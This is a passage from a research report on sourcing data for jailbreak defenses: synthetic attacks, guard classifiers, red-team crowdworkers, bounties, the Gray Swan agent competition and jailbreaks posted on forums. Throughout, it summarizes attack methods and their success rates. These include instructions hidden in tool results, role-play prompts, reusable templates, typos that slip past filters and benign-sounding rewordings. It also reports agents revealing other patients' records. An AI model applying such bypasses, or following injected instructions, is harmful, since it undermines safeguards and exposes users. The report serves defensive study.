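The 79% figure overstates the attacker's success, because the attacker had mostly learned to elicit any response that OpenAI's moderation tool would flag. A flagged response counted as a success whatever the attacker's goal had been. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether responses met the specific goal, the success rate was 3%. A simpler version of their method, without the repeated attempts, reached 15%.

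The attacker did better at planting instructions in web pages and tool results to divert the target from its user's request. This kind of attack matters for an assistant that reads files and email. The goal-specific test was the only measure of success for these attacks, and the attacker passed it 35% of the time.

Both numbers depend on an automatic grader, and the attacker may be exploiting weaknesses in the grader instead of the target. Diversity is also hard to measure. One earlier method the researchers tested scored fairly well on diversity, but its attacks looked much alike to a human reader. *DiveR-CT* adds that rewards for differing from past attacks encourage variety early in training and then lose their effect. Beutel and colleagues didn't train a defense on their attacks, so their results don't show how much the extra variety would help a defender.

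### Making generated prompts less tidy

Prompts written by a language model tend to be grammatical, explicit and similar in style, unlike much of what people type. A classifier trained on them can learn to recognize that style instead of harmful intent. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a pair of guard classifiers that the company Astroware AI released in July 2026 and that anyone can download. They follow Anthropic's approach but read only the user's request. The developers used a constitution with 2,940 subcategories to build a collection of about 1.26 million prompts, and they copied the style of existing prompts to try to prevent the classifiers from relying on style.

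For each new prompt, the pipeline finds an existing prompt on a related topic to use as an anchor. A language model then writes a harmful request with the anchor's length, tone and vocabulary, and a harmless twin that uses much of the same vocabulary for a legitimate purpose. A request about arson, for example, might be paired with a question about how investigators detect accelerants. The developers apply disguises such as role-play to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that the classifier can't treat the disguise itself as a sign of harm. They also corrected for length, because the model tended to write longer prompts than they asked for.

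For an early version of the classifier, the developers translated only the harmful training prompts into other languages. As a result, the classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers trained the released version on both harmful and harmless prompts in 46 languages, but the problem persists. In their multilingual tests, the smaller model wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in a group of South Asian languages that includes Hindi and Tamil, and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages.

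On seven mostly English public benchmarks, the smaller model averaged an F1 score of 90.9 out of 100 and the larger model averaged 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open classifiers tested. The smaller model wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives conflicting rates for the larger model, 4.7% and 7.7% in one place and 3.5% and 9.6% in another.

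The developers argue that many of the misses were labeling errors in the benchmarks. They reviewed 1,420 errors and decided that 77% of the supposedly missed harmful prompts were harmless, such as a request for a joke about men. Correcting for this cut the smaller model's miss rate to 3.1%. But they judged the prompts by their own constitution, so a disputed label may just reflect a different rule about what to block.

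The anchors contain a little real user text and a good deal of indirect influence from real attackers. The developers list about 161,000 source prompts, used as anchors or as difficult training examples. About 10,700 of them, or 7%, come from WildChat and ToxicChat, two collections of real users' prompts. The largest source, with nearly 50,000 prompts, is WildGuard's data, which is mostly synthetic but draws on tactics that WildTeaming collected from user logs.

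A provider that keeps no conversations could use the same public collections, though the real prompts in them are as old as those behind WildJailbreak. It isn't clear how much the anchors helped, because the developers didn't publish a comparison with a classifier trained without them.

The benchmark scores are inconclusive, partly because some anchors and tests come from the same datasets. The larger model's biggest leads over the best competing score were 8.9 points on ToxicChat and 7.3 on WildGuard's test. The developers took anchors from the training portions of both datasets. They excluded the test portions, but prompts from the same collection still tend to resemble each other. But the model also led by 6.4 points on an OpenAI test that isn't among the listed anchor sources, and it trailed on one benchmark whose training data the developers did use.

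The developers also describe a weekly cycle in which outsiders attack the guarded system for four days, then the team spends three days retraining the classifier on the successful attacks. They haven't yet published results showing how much harder the classifier becomes to beat each week.

### Why harmless traffic still matters

Even when a defense is trained only on synthetic attacks, nearly all the requests it screens in use will be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests in a day, and 300 of them are jailbreak attempts. Its classifier catches 95% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

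| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 300 | 285 |
| Harmless requests | 9,999,700 | about 10,000 |

Only about one flag in 36 is a real attack. If the provider raised its detection rate from 95% to 100%, it would catch 15 more attacks but remove none of the false alarms. Halving the false-positive rate would spare about 5,000 harmless requests from being flagged. For half the flags to be real attacks, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.003%.

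Just checking that a classifier meets such a low rate takes a lot of harmless text. A provider would need to test about 100,000 harmless requests with no false alarms to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.003%. The 0.38-point increase Anthropic measured in 2025 was about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

The requests also have to resemble the provider's own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues allowed a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, but the rate on Anthropic's production traffic was 0.073% with the older design and 0.038% with the exchange classifier. WildChat overestimated refusals there, but it could underestimate them for a company whose customers ask more about sensitive subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that on WildChat's chemistry conversations, its classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests in addition to those Claude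 itself refused.

A provider can learn some of this from its own traffic without storing any text. When attacks are as rare as in the example, almost every flag is a false alarm, so the provider can get a good estimate of the false-positive rate by counting the share of traffic flagged. But a count doesn't show which subjects the classifier gets wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports reducing false positives in preliminary experiments by identifying harmless subjects that the classifier blocked too often, adding them to the allowed list and retraining. Doing the same requires a person or a program to examine the flagged requests for long enough to work out what they have in common.

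## Attacks from paid testers, competitions and public forums

A developer can also learn from people who attack its models openly, by hiring testers, offering a bounty, entering its models in a competition or collecting jailbreaks that users have posted online. If the insurance firm's provider kept no conversations, it could still pay someone to try to get the firm's assistant to open a colleague's email. It would then have a full record of what worked and what failed, without using any customer's text.

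| Channel | Who attacks, and why | What they agree to | What the defender gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired testers | Recruits, for pay by the task or hour | The terms of the job | Whole conversations, often with the tester's notes and ratings |
| Bug bounty | Mostly vetted specialists, for a large prize | Program terms, often with a duty of secrecy | Attacks that meet a set standard |
| Competition | Anyone eligible, for prizes, rank or a job interview | Contest rules | Many attempts, with a judge's verdict on each |
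| Public posts | Hobbyists and other users, for their own reasons | Nothing | The prompt and its date, but often no proof that it works |

### Hired testers

One of the first large collections of attacks came from Anthropic. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers agreed to terms that warned them about offensive material, then picked a topic and wrote a short note on how they planned to attack. They talked with the model for about four turns, choosing the more harmful of two replies at each turn, and then rated their own success from 0 to 4. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or less than $2 per conversation.

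Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a model that scores how harmful a reply is, then used the scores in two defenses. The first generated 16 replies and kept the least harmful. The second used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to write replies that scored as less harmful. At the largest model size, both gave less harmful replies under attack than a model with only a prompt telling it to be harmless, although the first often did so by being evasive. Anthropic also published the attacks, after filtering out possible personal information, and acknowledged that someone could use them to train a more harmful model.

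The payment scheme affected what the workers produced. About 50 of them wrote roughly 80% of the attacks. Some used a fill-in-the-blank template to ask for insults about one group after another, which let them finish more tasks per hour. Nobody tried to get malicious code, even though the models had trained partly on code. Ganguli and colleagues had jailbroken a model by asking it to role-play a malevolent character, but the data they released contained no attacks of that kind.

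The workers were clearly trying to attack the model, but it was hard to tell whether they had succeeded. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Part of the difficulty was a lack of expertise, since a crowdworker who gets bomb-making instructions may not know whether they would work.

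### Bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders for reports of security flaws. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no tech company had a formal process for paying people who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs, although Anthropic described an invitation-only program it was already running. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against a safeguard it hadn't yet released. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in 2025 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak to $50,000.

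In its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, OpenAI asked for only one kind of attack, a single prompt that would get answers to five set biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would get $25,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Applicants gave their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted signed a non-disclosure agreement covering every prompt, response and finding. Other developers therefore can't learn from the attacks unless OpenAI shares them.

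Someone who stumbles on an ordinary jailbreak may not find anyone who will pay for it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists Google's program as accepting several kinds of attack on models but excluding jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) also excluded jailbreaks from the public safety bounty it launched in March, and instead covers them in occasional private campaigns on particular harms.

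The launch of Fable 5 shows how a bounty for universal jailbreaks can miss narrower techniques. SecurityWeek reported that outside bounty hunters spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. The bypass that Amazon's researchers reported was narrower. It got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same and classed the technique as minor. A bounty hunter who found it would have had little chance of a prize, but it still led to the model's suspension. Anthropic has since opened a program on HackerOne, a bounty platform, where researchers can submit any potential cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 for review.

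In July 2026, Anthropic also proposed a scale for grading such reports. It adds up four scores: how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it. A publicly posted jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, but the same jailbreak can get zero, and so rank as less severe, if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The lower score makes sense if no one else has found the jailbreak, but a provider with no record of its traffic would struggle to check that.

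Old bounty reports are useful for testing new models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 0DIN, a bounty program covering models from many companies, reruns its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new release. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The first two figures suggest progress against known attacks. The third is harder to interpret because 0DIN lost access when Anthropic suspended the model. 0DIN also sells security-testing tools, and Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog or the standard for a working jailbreak.

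### The Gray Swan competition

Competitions attract many more attackers than bounties do. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a website called the Arena where people attack AI models for prizes. Its first contest, held in the fall of 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes and drew 631 participants and 100,000 attempts, according to Gray Swan (2024). By October 2026, it was offering $300,000 in a challenge backed by leading AI labs, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

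*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest Gray Swan held from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Participants attacked agents, which are models that can act through tools, in 44 simulated settings. In one setting, they tried to get a medical assistant to look up and reveal another patient's records. They didn't know which of 22 models they were attacking. An automated judge gave a quick verdict on each attempt, and participants could appeal to human experts.

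In one competition, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The prize pool was $171,800, or about ten cents per attempt and $2.77 per success. This excludes the cost of building the platform, running the models and judging the results, but it suggests that a developer can buy attacks in bulk quite cheaply.

About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper's overall rate is 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, the rate was 5.7% when participants attacked the agent directly in chat and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a log file. Only the direct attacks closely resemble the jailbreaks discussed so far. With hidden instructions, the person using the agent may be the victim, so a defender shouldn't treat all 62,000 successes as the same kind of attack.

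To build a test for other models, the organizers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and kept up to five for each model in each setting. This produced 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840. They then tried the attacks on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. With a single attack, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and with 10 to 100 attacks, most models broke them in nearly all. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models also tended to work on weaker ones, so a small developer could learn something from attacks on a larger company's model.

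The prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. Paying by quantity encourages people to reuse whatever works. Most successful attacks were tailored to one setting and model, but the organizers found groups of nearly identical prompts that worked in at least five settings. One was a template with a blank for the harmful request, which got Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to break the rules in 58% of the settings. A defender would need to remove near-duplicates before training on the results, as with a log of user prompts.

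Contest organizers can also pay for harmless examples. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* set aside $10,000 for over-refusals, harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused. The 20 participants with the highest number of valid submissions would get $500 each, and each participant's submissions had to differ meaningfully from one another. Gray Swan got these examples without searching customers' chats. It also offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, which would help bring in attackers with different habits.

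### Do labels for tactics help detection?

Organizers who know what each participant was trying to do can label the attacks in more detail. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students at Sapienza University in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva, a small Italian language model. They divided the students among nine tasks, such as getting dangerous information, provoking biased statements and uncovering a secret word in the model's instructions. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, and 185 of the attacks succeeded.

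Giarrusso and colleagues labeled the tactics in every conversation by hand and grouped them into seven families. Impersonation and fiction, which includes role-play, appeared in 696 conversations (51.0%) and succeeded 15.1% of the time. Gradually steering the model with false premises or escalating requests succeeded 17.2% of the time, and disguising the text with misspellings or codes succeeded 9.4% of the time. Students who asked without using any tactic succeeded 6.4% of the time. Most conversations combined several tactics, so these rates don't isolate the effect of any one of them.

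The 51% figure applies to these students and these tasks, and real users might favor other tactics. But it contrasts with Anthropic's 2022 dataset, in which the researchers noticed no role-play attacks. By 2025, anyone could copy a famous role-play prompt. The students used versions of one, Do Anything Now, in 22 conversations, and seven of those attacks succeeded.

The researchers then tested whether their list of tactics could help another model recognize jailbreaks. They showed GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 detected 65.9% of the attacks without the list and 78.0% with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With the list, it detected 13 attacks it had missed, but it also missed two it had caught without the list.

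However, the test included no harmless conversations, so a detector that called everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. A long list of tricks might just have made GPT-5 more likely to call any conversation a jailbreak. The researchers had also refined the list using conversations from the same challenge, which could have made it fit these attacks unusually well. In a second test, on naming the families of tactics in each conversation, GPT-5 identified 22% of them without the list and only 26% with it. The dataset was too small to train a dedicated detector, so it is unclear whether labels like these would improve one.

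### Jailbreaks that users post

Some users publish their jailbreaks for free, and defenders can collect them without access to any provider's logs. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 across 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers and prompt-sharing websites. They identified 1,405 jailbreaks, relying largely on the posters' own tags. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly about which were jailbreaks.

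Developers could use the remaining 13,735 prompts as harmless training examples that look like attacks, since many jailbreaks closely resembled ordinary prompts that ask the model to play a character in a game or story.

The people who wrote these prompts hadn't agreed to take part in a study. Shen and colleagues used only public data, didn't try to identify anyone and reported their results in aggregate. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 79% of which posted only one. But 28 accounts posted and refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most active account shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models.

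To find out how long the jailbreaks kept working, the researchers tried them on three versions of GPT-3.5. They grouped the jailbreaks by wording, took 55 from the 11 largest groups, and combined each one with hundreds of forbidden questions.

| GPT-3.5 version | Questions answered without a jailbreak | Average with a jailbreak | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
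| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the forbidden questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered anyway. For illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% of questions asked plainly and 51.7% of those asked with a jailbreak.

The posted jailbreaks therefore lost little of their effectiveness between the March and June versions, but most of it by November. The earliest of five that worked especially well on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been online for more than 240 days. Three versions are too few to show when OpenAI fixed the problem, but the prompts had been public for months.

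By November, the model was less likely to answer a question with a jailbreak than without one. It even refused simple arithmetic questions that included an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized the jailbreak prompts. Putting typos in 10% of the words raised the most effective jailbreak's success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. A defender who collects public jailbreaks and blocks close matches can stop people who copy them, but not those who make small changes.

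Some attacks take a long time to become public. Groups of related jailbreaks reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days after first appearing on Reddit or Discord. One group took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because users had asked each other not to repost the prompts, to avoid detection. Less popular jailbreaks could also be dangerous. Three from outside the largest groups still worked more than 80% of the time on the November version, and two of those came from Discord.

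Public claims of a jailbreak can also be wrong. In June 2026, Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported on a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Anthropic examined the examples and replied that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but a defender still has to run a posted prompt and judge the response before counting it as a jailbreak.

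Developers can also ask the public to report jailbreaks that others have posted. In May 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on forums and social media that could elicit information about biological threats.

### Who doesn't take part

A developer knows what hired testers and contestants are trying to do because it assigned the task. In a customer log, by contrast, a request for thriller dialogue about breaking into an email account might come from a novelist rather than an attacker. Testers can also explain what they tried, and their agreement can allow the developer to keep the attack for years, train on it or publish it.

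But the developer also chooses the goals, so it mostly learns about dangers it has already thought of. The students in Rome had nine tasks, and OpenAI's bounty had five questions. Someone attacking the insurance firm's assistant might want something its provider never thought of, such as getting it to approve a false claim.

Contest rules create other differences between participants and criminals. Gray Swan requires people to write their attacks by hand and bans automated tools. It also bars them from sharing jailbreaks until it has awarded the prizes, and excludes minors and anyone in Russia, North Korea, Iran, Syria or Cuba. These rules help keep a contest fair and legal, but real attackers can use scripts, trade prompts and live anywhere.

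Time limits and prizes favor methods that work quickly. The students didn't have the time or computing resources to develop attacks with optimization algorithms, but they could try strings that earlier researchers had found that way. Attacks that relied mainly on these strings succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations, a higher rate than for any of the seven families of human tactics.

Participants also don't need to hide, because they can make hundreds of blatant attempts without risking a ban. A criminal may spread the attempts across several accounts or keep each message innocuous, and a classifier trained on contest attacks might learn little about these tactics. Contestants can stop once a judge accepts the answer, while someone planning a real attack needs instructions that work.

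Some skilled attackers will never enter a contest or post on a forum. A working jailbreak may be worth more to a criminal than a bounty, especially if claiming the bounty requires a name and an affiliation. Even the Discord users who asked others to keep their prompts quiet had shared them with a group that researchers could join. If an attacker tells nobody, the attack will be missing from all of these collections and may appear only in the provider's own traffic.

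## How far the sources differ and what each one misses

A provider that keeps no logs can still generate attacks, buy them or copy them from public forums. How much it loses depends on how closely those attacks resemble its real users' attacks, and on whether a defense trained on them also stops what users try. Researchers can check the first by comparing the text of two collections, and the second by training a defense on one collection and testing it on the other.

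### Can a classifier tell the sources apart?

A two-sample test compares equal numbers of prompts from two collections, such as 5,000 logged attacks and 5,000 synthetic ones. A language model converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style. Researchers train a simple classifier on most of the embeddings to predict which collection each prompt came from, then test it on the rest.

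The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen logged attack as more likely to be logged than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the two collections perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing. As a check, researchers can split one collection at random and run the same test on the two halves, which should give about 0.5.

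*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used this test to compare its safety-training prompts with three benchmarks of harmful requests. The AUC was between 0.964 and 0.998, compared with 0.503 for two random halves of the training data. A different embedding model gave almost the same results. These results show that datasets built for similar purposes can be very easy to tell apart, but they don't show how far logged attacks differ from synthetic ones, because all the datasets were curated.

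The training and test prompts differed partly in subject matter. Categories of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts together accounted for 14% of the training data but 39% of the benchmarks. Malware and cyberattacks, for example, were 2.1% of the training prompts and 11.8% of the test prompts. After ordinary safety training, models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in the categories that were rare in training and 16.5% in the others.

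Kumar and colleagues reduced both figures without collecting new data by presenting the training examples in stages, from easy to hard. Harmful responses fell to 7.5% in the thinly covered categories and 4.4% in the others. So a better training method can make up for some of what a dataset lacks, although harmful responses were still about 1.7 times as common in the thinly covered categories.

The staged method cut the average rate of harmful responses on the three benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. On held-out examples from the training datasets, it beat ordinary training by only one to three percentage points, so a test on familiar data would have shown little of this improvement.

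A high AUC can overstate how much two sources differ. If a language model writes tidier or longer prompts than people do, a classifier can separate the two collections by style even if they contain the same tactics. HaloGuard's developers copied the style of existing prompts to avoid such differences. A provider could also have a model describe each attack's tactic in a standard format, then run the test on the descriptions.

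A low AUC can hide a serious gap, because the few real attacks that a synthetic collection misses might include the one universal jailbreak that matters. Suppose 2% of real attacks use a tactic missing from the synthetic collection, and the other 98% are indistinguishable from synthetic attacks. Even the best possible classifier would reach an AUC of only 0.51. When Kumar and colleagues compared random halves of the same data, their result varied by about 0.014 between rounds of testing, so they could easily have missed a difference that small.

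Withholding whole datasets from training measures how the gap affects the defense itself, which is what a provider cares about. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) trains jailbreak detectors on four datasets and tests them on five others. But the test includes only 100 harmless prompts, all from one dataset. One false alarm changes the false-positive rate by a percentage point, so the test can't show whether a detector meets the 0.1% rate a large service might need.

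### Reweighting synthetic attacks

If synthetic attacks contain the right tactics in the wrong proportions, a developer can correct for this by reweighting them. Each example gets a weight equal to how common its kind is among real attacks divided by how common it is among synthetic ones. During training, an example with a weight of 3 counts as much as three ordinary examples. Here is an invented case:

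| Tactic | Share of synthetic attacks | Share of real attacks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Translation | 29% | 30% | 1.03 |
| Splitting up the request | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| A tactic the generator never used | 0% | 10% | None possible |

Reweighting works well for role-play and translation. It is less reliable for split requests, because the ten among 1,000 synthetic attacks would carry more than a fifth of the total weight, and any quirk in those ten could distort the classifier. Reweighting can't help with the last tactic because the synthetic set has no examples of it, so the developer has to find or create one.

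Developers can calculate weights without sorting attacks into tactics by using the classifier from a two-sample test with equal numbers of real and synthetic attacks. If it gives a synthetic attack an 80% chance of being real, the weight is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. But when the sources are as easy to separate as the datasets in the Kumar study, nearly every synthetic example gets a weight close to zero, and a few unusual ones dominate the training. The method also requires a sample of real attacks, so a provider that has never kept any would have to use somebody else's, which may not resemble the attacks it receives.

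Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, worked out mathematically when a classifier trained on synthetic data will work on real data. They assume that an example gets the same label in both sources. If the synthetic data covers everything in the real data, and nothing is vastly rarer in the synthetic data than in the real data, then adding synthetic examples reduces errors at about the same rate as adding real ones.

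The guarantee fails if the synthetic data doesn't cover part of the real data. A sufficiently flexible classifier can then be almost perfect on synthetic examples and wrong about nearly everything in the uncovered part. Generating or testing on more examples from the same source doesn't help, because a classifier that fails on the uncovered part would give the same answers on those examples as one that handles it well.

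Odunlami and colleagues showed that an image classifier can do well on synthetic images and fail on real ones. They took 10,400 photographs of bears and big cats and used four image generators to make synthetic counterparts. Then they deliberately built a bad classifier by training it on correctly labeled synthetic images and wrongly labeled photographs. It misclassified 0.5% of the synthetic images and 99.25% of the real ones.

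Ordinary training almost certainly wouldn't produce such a classifier. When the researchers trained 90 models on synthetic images alone, those that made fewer errors on synthetic images also tended to make fewer on real ones. For one generator, the error rate on synthetic images explained 92% of the variation in the error rate on real images. A separate classifier could still tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, so training on synthetic data can work reasonably well even when a two-sample test finds a large gap.

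One possible reason is mathematical. If a classifier must give similar answers to similar examples, its extra errors on real data are limited to examples that are too far from anything in the synthetic data. A jailbreak classifier should therefore handle a small variation on a synthetic attack but might fail on an attack based on an entirely new idea. Attacks are also likely to be harder to handle than the bear photographs, because nobody chose those photographs to fool a classifier.

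### Evidence from toxic speech

Much of the research on transfer between sources concerns toxic speech, such as insults and hate, rather than jailbreaks. Unlike an insult, which is usually obviously harmful, a jailbreak may contain nothing offensive.

In *Towards Safer AI Moderation*, Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard on synthetic and human-labeled data. On GPT HateCheck, a set of messages written by a language model, the two tools averaged an F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. On ten human-labeled datasets that the researchers merged, mostly social media posts and comments, OpenAI's tool scored 0.77 and Llama Guard 0.74. The researchers blame the drop on classifiers that have learned the predictable patterns of synthetic text.

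Other results in the study weaken that explanation. Both tools scored only 0.56 on another synthetic set with subtler offensive language, which suggests that they have trouble detecting implicit hostility whatever its source. The human labels are also questionable. A tweet in which someone mentions having eaten yellow snow as a child is labeled unsafe, so a tool loses points for reasonably allowing it.

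Training on human-written text didn't solve the problem either. Machlovi and colleagues trained a classifier on about 237,000 examples from the merged collection. It scored 0.89 on held-out examples from that collection, but between 0.52 and 0.56 on four other tests of hateful or offensive language. How closely the training data resembled the test seems to have mattered more than whether a person had written it.

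*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an older study with a cleaner comparison. The researchers collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to a public chatbot over two weeks in 2023. Four of them labeled the messages, except those an automated tool had rated very unlikely to be toxic. About 7% were toxic. The researchers then trained the same small language model separately on half of this data and on samples from each of six older datasets, and tested every version on the other half.

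The version trained on chatbot messages had an F1 score of 72.1 out of 100. The best of the other datasets, a collection of abusive conversations with earlier chatbots, gave a score of 51.6. Combining all six gave only 42.7, so adding more kinds of data didn't make up for the lack of relevant data.

These results favor real chat logs, but the test gave them an advantage. The training and test messages came from the same website in the same two weeks, and some may have come from the same people. A log from another product, or from a year earlier, would probably have helped less.

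### Evidence from jailbreaks

ToxicChat also includes a small test of jailbreak detection. Lin and colleagues labeled 1.75% of the messages as jailbreak attempts, so the test half contained fewer than 100. The table shows how three versions of the model performed on them. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were toxic.

| Training data | Jailbreaks flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot messages | 83.5% | 75.9% |
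| ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Six older datasets combined | 5.1% | 50.2% |

A model trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset designed for hate speech, caught almost as many jailbreaks as one trained on real messages. But four out of five of its flags were wrong, so it may have caught so many partly because it flagged so much of everything. That many false alarms would make it impractical to use. When the researchers combined ToxiGen with the five other datasets, the model lost nearly all of its ability to catch jailbreaks.

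More recent work shows that a small set of constructed attacks can greatly improve safety training. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) took harmful requests that a model refused when worded plainly and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. They kept the 830 to 1,330 disguised requests that the model answered, then trained it to respond to each one as it had to the plain version.

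They tested the trained models on requests from two other datasets, ClearHarm and WildGuard's test set, using both familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, attack success fell from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm and from 47.2% to 8.4% on WildGuard's test set. Before training, all five models tested were less vulnerable on WildGuard's test set than on ClearHarm, but after training, four were more vulnerable on it, which may be a sign of a distribution gap.

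The results from Irpan and colleagues are good evidence that training on constructed attacks can help against attacks from another collection. They are weaker evidence about attacks by real users, because most of the WildGuard test set is synthetic. Irpan and colleagues describe its prompts as human-annotated, but that means only that people labeled them. The results also combine familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks, so they don't show how much worse the models did on the unfamiliar ones.

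The training also made Gemini 2.5 Flash more cautious. It answered 73.1% of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, down from 98.1%. The training data included no such prompts, and the researchers expect that adding some would help. A gentler version of the method, which adjusts the model's internal activations instead of its responses, kept the answer rate at 95.2%, but attacks still succeeded 24.0% of the time on WildGuard's test.

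Sometimes an attacker can get a harmful request answered just by rewording it as a natural question. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that refused a harmful request would also refuse natural-sounding questions about the same thing. The rewordings succeeded for 82% of requests on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. In a talk on the same work, *LLM Safety Training & Semantically Related Natural Prompts*, Addepalli (2025) reported that GPT-4o refused every original request but answered reworded versions of more than 90% of them.

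Those figures seem to count a request as broken if any of its many rewordings worked, so they don't mean that most rewordings succeed. The models are also old now. But the study reveals a weakness in attack collections that consist mainly of recognizable tricks, because a classifier that has learned to spot role-play and strange strings of characters won't find either in a plain question.

Addepalli and colleagues found that defenses that slightly alter a prompt had little effect on the rewordings. These defenses rely on the fact that many artificial attacks stop working if a few words change. A defender who tested them only on such attacks would have overestimated how well they protect a model.

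Automated testing can also miss weaknesses that human attackers find. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li et al., 2024) and *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) both found that human testers could beat defenses that had resisted automated attacks.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains the same jailbreak defense on equal numbers of logged, synthetic and red-team attacks. Lin and colleagues come closest, but most of their older datasets contain ordinary toxic text rather than attacks on a chatbot, and they don't include red-teaming. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, Markov and colleagues added production data to synthetic data instead of comparing the two. WildGuard's developers removed parts of its training data, but those parts differed greatly in size.

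For a fair test, researchers could train three copies of a classifier, each on 20,000 attacks from a different source plus the same harmless text. They would set all three to the same false-positive rate and test them on real attacks from a later month, ideally on several products. They would also need to repeat the comparison at equal cost, because a developer who can afford 20,000 labeled attacks from logs might be able to generate a million synthetic ones. Odunlami and colleagues recommend using far more synthetic examples than real ones.

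*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar experiment in network security, comparing intrusion detectors trained on real, synthetic and mixed traffic. All were tested on real traffic. The F1 score was 0.97 with real training data, 0.96 with synthetic data and 0.87 with the mixture. The paper attributes the mixture's lower score to a change in the balance between attacks and normal traffic. A developer who adds a few logged attacks to a synthetic dataset should therefore check that balance before concluding that the logs didn't help.

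Synthetic data did less well in *Lev-3B* (2026), a study of computer security logs. Models trained with synthetic examples scored higher on familiar types of log but no higher on types withheld from training. These models also trained for longer, which may explain the gain on familiar logs. Neither study involves jailbreaks, and network traffic has a much more regular structure than conversation. But together they suggest that synthetic examples can be a good substitute for real ones of the same kind, yet may not prepare a defense for new kinds.

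### Attacks that logs don't contain

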